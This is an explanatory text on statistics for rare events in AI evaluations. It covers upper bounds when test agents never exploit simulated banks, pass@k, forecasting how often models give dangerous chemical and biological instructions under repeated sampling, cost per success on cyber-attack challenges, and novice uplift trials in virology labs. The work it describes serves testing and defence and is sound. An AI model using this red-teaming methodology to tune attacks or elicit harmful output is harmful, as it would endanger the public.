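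Analysts therefore have to take r from somewhere else, such as earlier trials on similar tasks or an easier outcome in the same trial. For example, Peng and colleagues also asked agents to find the flaw in each incident without exploiting it. All or nearly all of the eight agent configurations found the flaw in six incidents, none found it in four, and only one found it in each of five others. If the remaining seven incidents are treated as alike, these figures imply an r of about 0.5 for detection. The correlation for exploitation may be higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

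### The beta-binomial model

An analyst who has a plausible value for r can calculate a bound between the two extremes. The **beta-binomial model** gives each task j its own success rate θⱼ and assumes that these rates follow a Beta distribution:

- kⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, θⱼ), where kⱼ is the number of successes in nⱼ attempts;
- θⱼ ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ), where μ is the average rate and φ sets how alike the tasks are.

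A large φ puts every task close to μ, and a small one pushes most tasks towards 0 or 1. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + φ). The probability that all n attempts at one task fail is the product

[(1 − μ)φ/φ] × [((1 − μ)φ + 1)/(φ + 1)] × … × [((1 − μ)φ + n − 1)/(φ + n − 1)].

Raising this to the power M gives the probability that every attempt fails on all M tasks. The 95% upper bound is the μ at which that probability is 5%. For 22 tasks with five attempts each, the results are as follows.

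| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 61 | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 37 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.8 | 26 | 10.8% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 22 | 12.7% | 12.7% |

The effective sample size is less exact here because it matches the variance of the average, not the probability of an all-zero record. It is conservative in this example. With r taken from the detection results, the upper bound on the exploit rate is roughly 6% to 8%. An analyst who doesn't trust that value of r can report an upper bound of 12.7%.

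Agents' results can cluster strongly by task. In their paper on *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general-purpose AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the success rate was either 0 or 1. A binomial model with one shared rate for similar tasks can't produce that pattern, and AISI's summary of *HiBayES* reports that a beta-binomial version fitted the data better. If an AI model nearly always repeats its first result on a task, the second to tenth attempts add little information about other tasks.

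### Partial pooling

Analysts could estimate a success rate for each task separately, but five attempts per task are too few for that. They could instead combine all the attempts into one rate, which ignores real differences. A **hierarchical model** takes a middle course called partial pooling. In its simplest form,

- kⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ);
- ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = αⱼ;
- αⱼ ~ Normal(α, σ²).

The second line converts each rate to log-odds, which can take any value. The third assumes that the tasks' log-odds vary around a common average α with standard deviation σ. The analyst sets priors on α and σ and estimates them together with the task rates. If the tasks look alike, the estimate of σ is small and each task's estimate moves strongly towards the average, whereas estimates for very different tasks stay close to each task's own data.

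The beta-binomial model does the same thing with simpler arithmetic. Its estimate for a task with k successes in n attempts is (μφ + k)/(φ + n). In the bank example, μ is 15% and the r of 0.09 corresponds to a φ of about 10.7. The estimate for bank A falls from 40% to 23%, and bank D's rises from 0 to 10%. The increase for D is sensible if D is a bank like the others, but not if its server never started, because then no attempt could have succeeded. Partial pooling assumes that the tasks are comparable, so testers still have to remove broken ones first.

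Luettgau and colleagues add levels for models, subject areas and benchmarks. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Combining all the answers gives about 78%, which is closer to the reasoning score because most of the questions were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two areas' scores. Which figure is right depends on whether the estimand gives equal weight to questions or to areas.

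Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where normal approximations are unreliable. Their GAIA example had few attempts per task but 11,650 observations in total, so it is a limited test of that claim. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison of four methods, examined small data sets directly. On an agent benchmark, estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data under the hierarchical model than under the cluster bootstrap. This stability doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because a strong prior also keeps an estimate from moving.

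In the coding and reasoning example, the prior on overall log-odds is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability on success rates between about 12% and 88%. This prior suits ordinary question sets, but it gives a rate below 1% a probability of about two in a million. Using it in a trial of rare exploits would almost rule out the most likely answer from the start. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to catch such problems.

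### Trying again

Attackers can often repeat a failed attempt. Since B independent attempts with success rate p all fail with probability (1 − p)^B, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^B.

At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. But applying this formula to an average success rate can give a badly wrong answer, because the average may combine tasks with very different success rates. In each column of the next table, the average success rate on a single attempt is 1%.

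| Attempts per task | Every task has a 1% rate | 10% of tasks have a 10% rate, the rest 0% | 1% of tasks have a 100% rate, the rest 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

The entries are the average share of tasks solved at least once. Repeated attempts eventually solve nearly all tasks if each has a small chance of success, but they add nothing if 1% of tasks are easy and the rest are impossible. The formula with a single p gives the highest possible share for any mixture of tasks with the same average, because each additional attempt adds less than the one before.

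In all three columns, an attacker who makes one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen targets has a 63% chance of at least one success. Variation between tasks therefore protects a particular bank from a persistent attacker, but not banks as a group from an attacker who tries each of them once.

All three cases produce successes at the same 1% rate when each task is attempted once, so testers need repeated attempts at the same tasks to tell them apart. Those repeats leave less budget for new tasks, which do more to narrow the estimate of the average. The best design depends on whether the attackers of concern will persist with one target or move on. Peng and colleagues ran each agent once per incident, so their trial doesn't show how much persistence would help. If the success rate were 2% on every incident, 110 independent attempts would all fail about 11% of the time, but 100 attempts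 at each incident would succeed at least once on an average of 87% of the incidents.

### Pass@k and best-of-k

Many benchmarks report retries as **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The obvious estimate puts the observed success rate into the formula above, but for k greater than 1 this is too low on average. The usual alternative, which Milletarì and Kundu credit to Chen and colleagues, uses n attempts with c successes and asks what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain at least one success:

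pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Bank A has two successes in five attempts, so only one of the ten possible groups of three contains no success, and its pass@3 is 90%. The simple formula gives 78%. Bank B's pass@3 is 60%, and Banks C and D each have a pass@3 of 0%, so the average across the four banks is 37.5%.

The estimator is unbiased, so it is right on average over many repeated trials, but it can be far off in a single one. If c is 0, every group contains only failures and the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to n. The uncertainty, however, grows with k. After n failures, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a success in k new attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). For bank D, this is 45% at k = 1, 83% at k = 3 and 95% at k = 5, so a reported pass@5 of zero from five attempts rules out almost nothing.

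Bayesian estimates avoid the false certainty of an estimate of zero. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes giving each question a prior and reporting an average with a credible interval. On mathematics benchmarks, this method ranked models more stably with fewer samples than pass@k did. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of at least one success in k new attempts after n failures is k/(n + k + 1), so bank D's three-attempt chance is 33% instead of zero. The paper tested its method on contest problems that models often solve, where the choice of prior matters much less than for bank D.

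Best-of-k scoring keeps the best result of k attempts, which matters when successes can differ in size. The best of five attempts at each bank gives $1,000, $4,600, $0 and $0, an average of $1,400, whereas the overall mean for a single attempt is $300. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a best-of-five score isn't comparable with a best-of-fifty score.

Pass@k and best-of-k also assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A thief can do this by checking whether money has arrived, but a novice who asks a model for 50 laboratory protocols, of which one would work, can't tell which one without testing them. Pass@50 would therefore overstate how much the model helps the novice.

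### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A deployed model may receive millions of times more requests than testers can send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a behaviour occurs under realistic prompts, loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this by using more information from each request than whether one reply was harmful.

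They define a query's **elicitation probability** as the probability that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each receives one reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the retry formula with a different rate for each query. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test may not include any of them. The forecast therefore estimates how the highest probabilities increase as the number of queries grows:

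1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score exceeded by one query in n is −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the largest values in a big sample approach a standard shape called the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale. This means each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by a constant factor. Suppose the best query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the best in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further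 tenfold increase, the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the best query in ten thousand and 1.7% for the best in a hundred thousand.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. They used small subsets of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all models and sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Some of the actual probabilities were too small to matter in practice, so even huge relative errors in forecasting them are harmless. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders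 of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which researchers can compute directly without sampling replies. This is a narrow proxy for useful help because the same information can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key term. The forecasts remained accurate and correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% three times out of four.

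The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits, along with the forecast's sensitivity to ten data points and its lack of an uncertainty estimate. A determined attacker does adapt, almost by definition. The method also needs some successes, or direct access to the model's probabilities. A query with no successes in 100 replies has an estimated p of zero and a score of minus infinity, which can't be used to fit a line. When fewer than ten queries had produced a success, Jones and colleagues raised the number of replies to 500. An agent trial like the 110 failed exploits provides neither successes nor these probabilities, so the method can't be applied to it.

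Later work partly supports the approach. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise its dependence on hand-crafted proxies for risk. Using direct estimates for each query, they found that extreme value theory could accurately predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test set. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a query could change its probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast may not hold if users phrase their queries even slightly differently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests combining the forecast with more precise estimates for individual queries.

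Angell and colleagues also measured how misleading one reply per query can be. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced its single most likely reply, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random replies. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With this many replies, even rare errors by the automatic judge that labels them can matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply on 63% of requests, even if the model were completely safe. The increase is believable, but its exact size depends on a judge error rate that would be negligible in an ordinary test.

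### What a success costs

The number of attempts needed for a success is hard to interpret without knowing what each attempt costs. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests models on cyber-attack tasks, proposes reporting the **expected cost per success**, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, or equivalently the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. On a challenge involving a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved because many criminals can afford those sums.

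The figure is an average, and an attacker who spends $224 on the encryption challenge has only about a 63% chance of success. A 95% chance would cost about $670. The estimate can also be very uncertain when there are few successes, and Irregular gives no intervals. A rate of 4.16% is close to one success in 24 runs. If that were the count, the exact 95% interval for the success rate would be 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000.

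If no run succeeds, the division has no answer. Irregular recommends stating how much the testers spent before they stopped, since a task that survives $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2. The exact bound makes this more precise. After n failures at a cost of c each, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is above

c/(3/n) = nc/3,

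or about a third of the money spent. The $10,000 supports a claim that a success would cost at least about $3,300, and the $2 supports a claim of about 67 cents. There is no corresponding upper limit, because the data are also consistent with a model that can never succeed at any price.

Both the average and the lower bound treat the runs as independent attempts with the same success rate. At $1 per attempt, a 1% average rate means an average of $100 per success for an attacker who picks a new target at random each time, however much the targets differ in difficulty. An attacker set on one target also pays $100 on average if every target has a 1% rate. But if attempts always succeed on 1% of targets and never on the rest, that attacker pays $1 for one of the vulnerable targets and cannot succeed against the others at any budget. Irregular notes that cost matters less where one detected failure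 alerts the defenders and closes the route.

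## How can two groups be compared when almost everyone fails?

An uplift trial compares two success rates, and if both are low, the result can depend on a few successes. The largest wet-lab uplift trial so far produced nine successes.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial in the summer of 2025. A few months earlier, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

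*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They could retry each task as often as they liked, and staff scored the samples without knowing which group they came from. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

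Five people in the internet arm and four in the AI arm managed this. The single-task counts in the table are the whole numbers that reproduce the published ratios and differences.

| Task | Internet (76 people) | AI (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
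| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |

The **risk ratio** is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. For the core tasks, its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. The trial therefore can't show that AI made no difference.

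The trial does limit how large the effect could have been. The difference between the two rates is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, far below the 21.6-point gain that Hong and colleagues had planned for. But that planned gain, from 18.8% to 40.4%, was also roughly a doubling, and a doubling is well inside the interval for the ratio. When nearly everyone fails, a trial can rule out a large absolute gain while leaving a large relative gain possible. The difference is the right measure for a reader who cares about how many extra novices would succeed, but a reader who expects the same multiplier to apply to more skilled people needs the ratio, which the trial constrains much less.

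Larger multipliers are less plausible, and a fivefold effect is outside the interval for the mid-2025 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Fisher's exact test

Active Site originally planned a z-test, which divides the difference between two observed rates by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. With only four or five successes in each arm, the normal distribution is a poor approximation. Hong and colleagues switched to Fisher's exact test in an analysis plan they finalised before unblinding, so they could not have chosen the test to suit the result.

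Fisher's test takes the total number of successes as given. If AI has no effect, the nine people who succeeded would have succeeded in either arm, and only the random assignment decided how many of them had AI. The probability that x of the nine were in the AI arm is

C(77, x) × C(76, 9 − x) / C(153, 9),

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up this probability for x from 4 to 9 gives 0.759, the published P-value. In other words, if AI did nothing, at least four of the nine successes would fall in the AI arm 76% of the time. The figure is not the probability that AI has no effect.

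The choice of test could have changed the conclusion if the nine successes had been split differently. With seven in the AI arm and two in the internet arm, the z-test would have given a P-value of 4.5%, and Active Site would have announced a significant benefit. Fisher's test would have given 8.6%. It would have been significant at the 5% level only if the AI arm had at least eight of the nine successes (eight gives a P-value of 1.8%).

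No split of nine successes has a P-value between 1.8% and 8.6%, so a test that nominally allows a 5% risk of a false positive actually allows only 1.8%. This makes Fisher's test cautious, and some statisticians prefer alternatives such as Barnard's test, which doesn't hold the total number of successes fixed and usually detects real effects a little more often. No choice of test would have made a result of four against five statistically significant.

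### People who left

Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in their assigned arms and counted whatever they had achieved, so the table includes cell culture successes by two of them in each arm. None of the 25 had completed the core tasks, so they all count as failures on the primary outcome.

Those zeros fit the estimand here because Active Site wanted to know what happens when novices get access to AI, and some novices who get access give up. Counting everyone in the group they were assigned to also preserves the benefit of randomisation. For example, if AI had encouraged weaker participants to stay, comparing only those who stayed would have made AI look less helpful than it was.

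Hong and colleagues also analysed only the 128 people who met the attendance rule, 64 in each arm. The core result barely changes, with four successes in the AI arm and five in the internet arm, a ratio of 0.80. If the 13 people missing from the AI arm and the 12 missing from the internet arm had stayed and done as well as the rest, they would have added about one success to each arm.

The choice of which participants to include matters more for cell culture. The P-value is 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who attended, with 51 successes against 40. The second result is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction for five tasks would set the threshold at 0.01. The smaller group also included anyone who finished all five tasks early, regardless of attendance, so success could in principle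 affect who was included.

### How many people a comparison needs

Active Site chose its sample size using simulations based on pilot work. It expected success rates in the internet arm of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, and 18.8% for all three after allowing for some correlation. The cell culture estimate was nearly right, but the other two were more than three times too high. These errors compounded because the primary outcome requires success on every core task.

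The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% risk of a false positive, and the 1.282 sets **power** of 90%, which means a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, n is 72, close to the 75 that Hong and colleagues planned for. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, however, n is 346, or roughly 350 people per arm. Fisher's test would need about 380.

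| Success rate without AI | People per arm to detect a doubling | Expected successes, both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86 | 52 |
| 6.6% | 346 | 69 |
| 1% | about 2,500 | 76 |
| 0.1% | about 25,600 | 77 |

The last column changes little once successes are rare. What a trial needs is about 75 successes, however many people it takes to get them, and Active Site got nine. Using the success rate observed in the internet arm, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect one of 3. (An **odds ratio** compares odds, meaning successes per failure, in place of success rates.)

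A trial with 700 people would be unusually large. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed researchers about 16 uplift studies. The median sample was 110 people, and only three studies had more than 1,000. The 16 studies covered several fields, and eight weeks of laboratory work costs far more per person than an afternoon of coding or writing.

Better planning would have helped, but relying on expert predictions alone would have left the trial too small. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% and 27% for the two arms. Detecting that difference would have required about 115 people per arm, only a third of the number needed to detect a doubling from the true starting rate. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. Testers could also recruit in batches and check the combined success rate after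 the first batch, without looking at which arm the successes came from. Active Site could not do this because it assigned all its participants at once.

Completion times can add information, but only on tasks that many people complete. The AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole study period. It also needed fewer tries, with a median of three against four. For the core tasks, the same average was 51.9 days without AI and 52.0 with it, out of a possible 53, because almost everyone ran out of time.

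### Borrowing from easier tasks

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks after seeing the results. In outline, the model for participant i on task j is

log-odds of success = αⱼ + βⱼ × AIᵢ + uᵢ,

where αⱼ reflects the task's difficulty, AIᵢ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest, βⱼ is the effect of AI on that task, and uᵢ is the person's general skill. Partial pooling draws the five values of βⱼ towards a common average. The model's risk ratio for the core tasks is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind it is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals include 1, and the probabilities of some benefit are 78% and 86%.

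Part of the change from a raw ratio of 0.79 to 1.32 occurs before any pooling. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, so completing the core tasks means succeeding at both virus production and cloning. The AI arm did better at virus production (a ratio of 1.54) and slightly worse at cloning (0.85). If success at one were independent of success at the other, the ratio for both would be 1.54 × 0.85, or about 1.3.

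The raw ratio is lower because a smaller share of the people who produced virus in the AI arm had also completed cloning (four of 14, compared with five of nine in the internet arm). A gap at least this large in the internet arm's favour would arise by chance about 20% of the time, so it is weak evidence that AI made the combination harder. The hierarchical model gives this overlap little weight because it infers the chance of succeeding at every task from performance on each task and from the person's skill.

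Pooling then adds information from tasks where success was more common. Four of the five tasks have ratios above 1, and the model pulls its estimate of the effect for cloning up towards theirs. Cell culture and micropipetting have the most influence because they had the most balanced or the most numerous successes. In a precision-weighted average of the five log odds ratios, these two tasks would supply more than half the weight. The evidence that AI helps people finish a sequence that 94% of participants failed therefore comes largely from tasks that most participants passed.

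That is reasonable if AI helps in much the same way on each task, for instance by explaining a procedure step by step. The five odds ratios vary no more than chance would produce, which is consistent with this, but with so few successes on the harder tasks, real differences could easily go unnoticed.

Hong and colleagues chose the model by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Including each person's skill improved the score (higher is better) from −362.7 to −309.0, while pooling the tasks improved it only from −310.8 to −309.0. Cross-validation therefore strongly supports including the skill term but provides almost no evidence on whether the effects of AI should be pooled.

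The transcripts give a specific reason for doubt about cloning, which required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular materials. They often got these wrong, although their instructions for cell culture were usable. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the transcripts for SecureBio and RAND and also found frequent incorrect advice. If the models were good at explaining procedures and bad at sequence analysis, success at cell culture is a poor guide to their effect on cloning. The 1.32 is best read as what the data suggest if AI's effects on these tasks resemble one another, not as a replacement for the primary result.

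### Ranking the failures

**Ordinal regression** takes account of partial progress, which all-or-nothing scoring ignores, without assuming how much progress each step represents. Hong and colleagues divided each of the four tasks that followed micropipetting into ordered steps and recorded the furthest step each person reached. Cloning had eight ranks, from never starting to completing both required products.

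The model then compares the arms at every step k:

ln[P(reaching step k or beyond) / P(stopping before it)] = aₖ + β × AI.

Each step has its own aₖ, which reflects how many people get that far. The effect β is assumed to be the same for all steps, which is called the proportional odds assumption. This suits zero-heavy data well because the calculation needs only the order of the outcomes. Failures at the bottom rank lowest, and nobody has to decide whether step 6 should count twice as much as step 3.

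The model estimates an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further, depending on the task. The low end is odds of only about four to one. The AI arm also had more people at 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent tests, because anyone who reaches step 5 has also passed steps 1 to 4, and the same people appear in all four tasks.

None of this shows that AI raised the chance of finishing. Suppose 100 people in each arm attempt a task. Without AI, 60 never start, 30 get partway and 10 finish. With AI, 40 never start, 50 get partway and 10 finish. The odds ratio is 2.25 for starting and 1 for finishing. Ordinal regression fits one odds ratio to both, so the result is an apparent benefit even though the same number of people finish in each arm.

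Something similar may have happened with cloning. The AI arm requested its first materials sooner than the internet arm, but both requested the correct materials at similar rates. Of the 22 steps, the AI arm was behind only at finishing the task. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible if people mainly lack time, but less so if a later step requires a skill that AI doesn't supply. Analysts can check the assumption by estimating a separate odds ratio at each step, though the estimate for the last step will again depend on very few people.

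### When one arm has no successes

If the internet arm had done slightly worse, none of its 76 people might have succeeded, compared with five of the 77 people with AI. Fisher's test would still work and would give a P-value of 3.0%, but ordinary logistic regression, which models the log-odds of success, could not give a finite estimate of the AI's effect.

Ordinary logistic regression can't give a finite estimate of the AI effect when the internet arm has no successes. It looks for the coefficients that make the data most likely, and the fit to that arm's 76 failures keeps improving as its estimated log-odds fall toward minus infinity. To keep the AI arm's rate at 5 in 77, the coefficient for AI has to rise by the same amount, without limit. Statisticians call this **separation**. Software usually stops after a set number of steps and reports the latest estimate, typically a coefficient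 of around 17 with a standard error in the thousands. The P-value is then close to 1, which an analyst could misread as no evidence of a difference, even though all five successes were in the AI arm.

Penalised regression prevents this by subtracting a penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood. In ridge regression, the penalty is a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients, so beyond some point increasing a coefficient raises the penalty more than it improves the fit. Firth's method uses a penalty based on the amount of information in the data. With two groups and nothing else in the model, it is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each count of successes and failures, and it gives an odds ratio of about 11.6 here.

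A weak prior does the same job in a Bayesian model. In this example, a normal prior on the log odds ratio with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5 gives a most likely odds ratio of 12, while a standard deviation of 1 gives 3.3. The central 95% of the first prior extends up to an odds ratio of about 134, and that of the second only up to about 7. The data show that AI probably helped but contain almost no information about how much, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior, as it does for any all-zero record. Analysts should report the result under more than one prior.

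They can also report a limit that needs no prior. If all k successes are in one of two arms of equal size and success is rare, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the risk ratio is approximately

0.05^(1/k) / (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

With five successes in the AI group and none in the control group, the lower bound on the ratio of success rates is about 1.2, so we can be 95% confident that AI raised the success rate by at least a fifth. These results put no upper limit on the ratio. With four successes to none, the lower bound is about 0.9, so AI could have slightly reduced the success rate.

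### A trial with written answers

A trial on computer-based tasks found a much clearer effect with models of about the same age. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight biosecurity-related benchmarks. The group with AI was "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

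The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, overstates the effect by repeating the claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The overstatement is modest here because both rates are low, but it grows quickly for more common outcomes. From a starting rate of 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to 81%, or about 1.6 times.

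Zhang and colleagues got a narrow interval from few people partly because each person answered many questions. Ten participants without a science background covered about 200 questions on six of the benchmarks, alternating between using AI and going without. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes differences in general ability. But the answers are clustered by person, so how well the result applies to other novices depends on how typical those ten are. The other 47 participants either used AI or went without, and most did a single task.

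The effect also varied widely by task. On a virology test, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 with AI. On a long virology design exercise, people with AI scored slightly lower than those without, 0.53 against 0.58. This may be because everyone received the scientific paper containing the key method.

On one coding task, nobody in either group scored at all. When that happens, Fisher's test always gives a P-value of 1, and the data provide no information about the ratio. About 15 people attempted each of these coding tasks. If eight of them were in one group, the exact upper bound on that group's success rate would be 31%, so the trial could have missed even a large effect.

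Zhang and colleagues did prepare for separation when they compared features of the participants' written responses, such as expressions of confidence. They checked for questions where all or none of the responses in one group had a feature, and switched to ridge regression when they found any. Ridge regression deliberately shrinks estimates toward zero, so an interval built around such an estimate can miss a large true effect.

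The two trials' results are compatible. Answering a written question is close to what the models do well on their own, and in Zhang and colleagues' trial the models alone often beat the novices who used them. Laboratory participants also had to notice bad advice and carry out good advice by hand. An effect on written answers therefore can't make up for having only nine successes in the laboratory.

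Newer models might change the laboratory result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that advice on the Active Site tasks became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, for example on cloning. Their evidence is about the advice, not what novices achieve with it, and no randomised wet-lab trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. If such models tripled the success rate on the core tasks, from 6.6% to about 20%, a new trial would need about 108 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase.

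## What goes wrong when zeros are shifted, merged or dropped?

Suppose testers give an old and a new version of an agent 100 attempts each at stealing money from simulated banks. The old version succeeds twice and the new one four times, stealing $1,000 each time. The overall mean doubles from $20 to $40 per attempt.

To express such a change as a percentage, researchers often analyse the logarithm of the outcome. Equal ratios then become equal differences, and a few huge values no longer dominate the average. Zero has no logarithm, so many researchers add 1 to every outcome and compare the averages of log(y + 1). Others use the inverse hyperbolic sine, log(y + √(y² + 1)), which is 0 at zero and close to log(2y) when y is large. Both methods are common in economics, where most of the debate about them has occurred. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (Benatia, Bellégo and Pape,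 2026) found 48 articles in the *American Economic Review* between 2016 and 2020 in which this kind of analysis involved zeros. About half added a constant, nearly a third dropped observations and 15% used the inverse hyperbolic sine.

In the bank example, neither transformation gives an answer anywhere near 100%, and both answers change with the unit of money.

| Unit of money | Recorded size of one success | Increase according to log(y + 1) | Increase according to the inverse hyperbolic sine |
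|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 1 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Dollars | 1,000 | 15% | 16% |
| Cents | 100,000 | 26% | 28% |

### Where the percentages come from

A failure contributes log(0 + 1) = 0 to the average. If there are *a* units to the dollar, a success worth *s* dollars contributes log(1 + *as*). With success rates p₁ and p₂, the difference between the two averages is

(p₂ − p₁) × log(1 + as).

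In dollars this is 0.02 × log(1,001) = 0.138, and e^0.138 − 1 is 15%. In cents the logarithm is 11.5 instead of 6.9, which gives 26%. To get the correct answer of 100%, the testers would have to count money in units of about a trillionth of a dollar.

The formula also uses the difference between the success rates, but a percentage increase depends on their ratio. If the rates had gone from 20% to 40%, the overall mean would again have doubled, but using log(y + 1) with y in dollars would give an estimated increase of nearly 300%.

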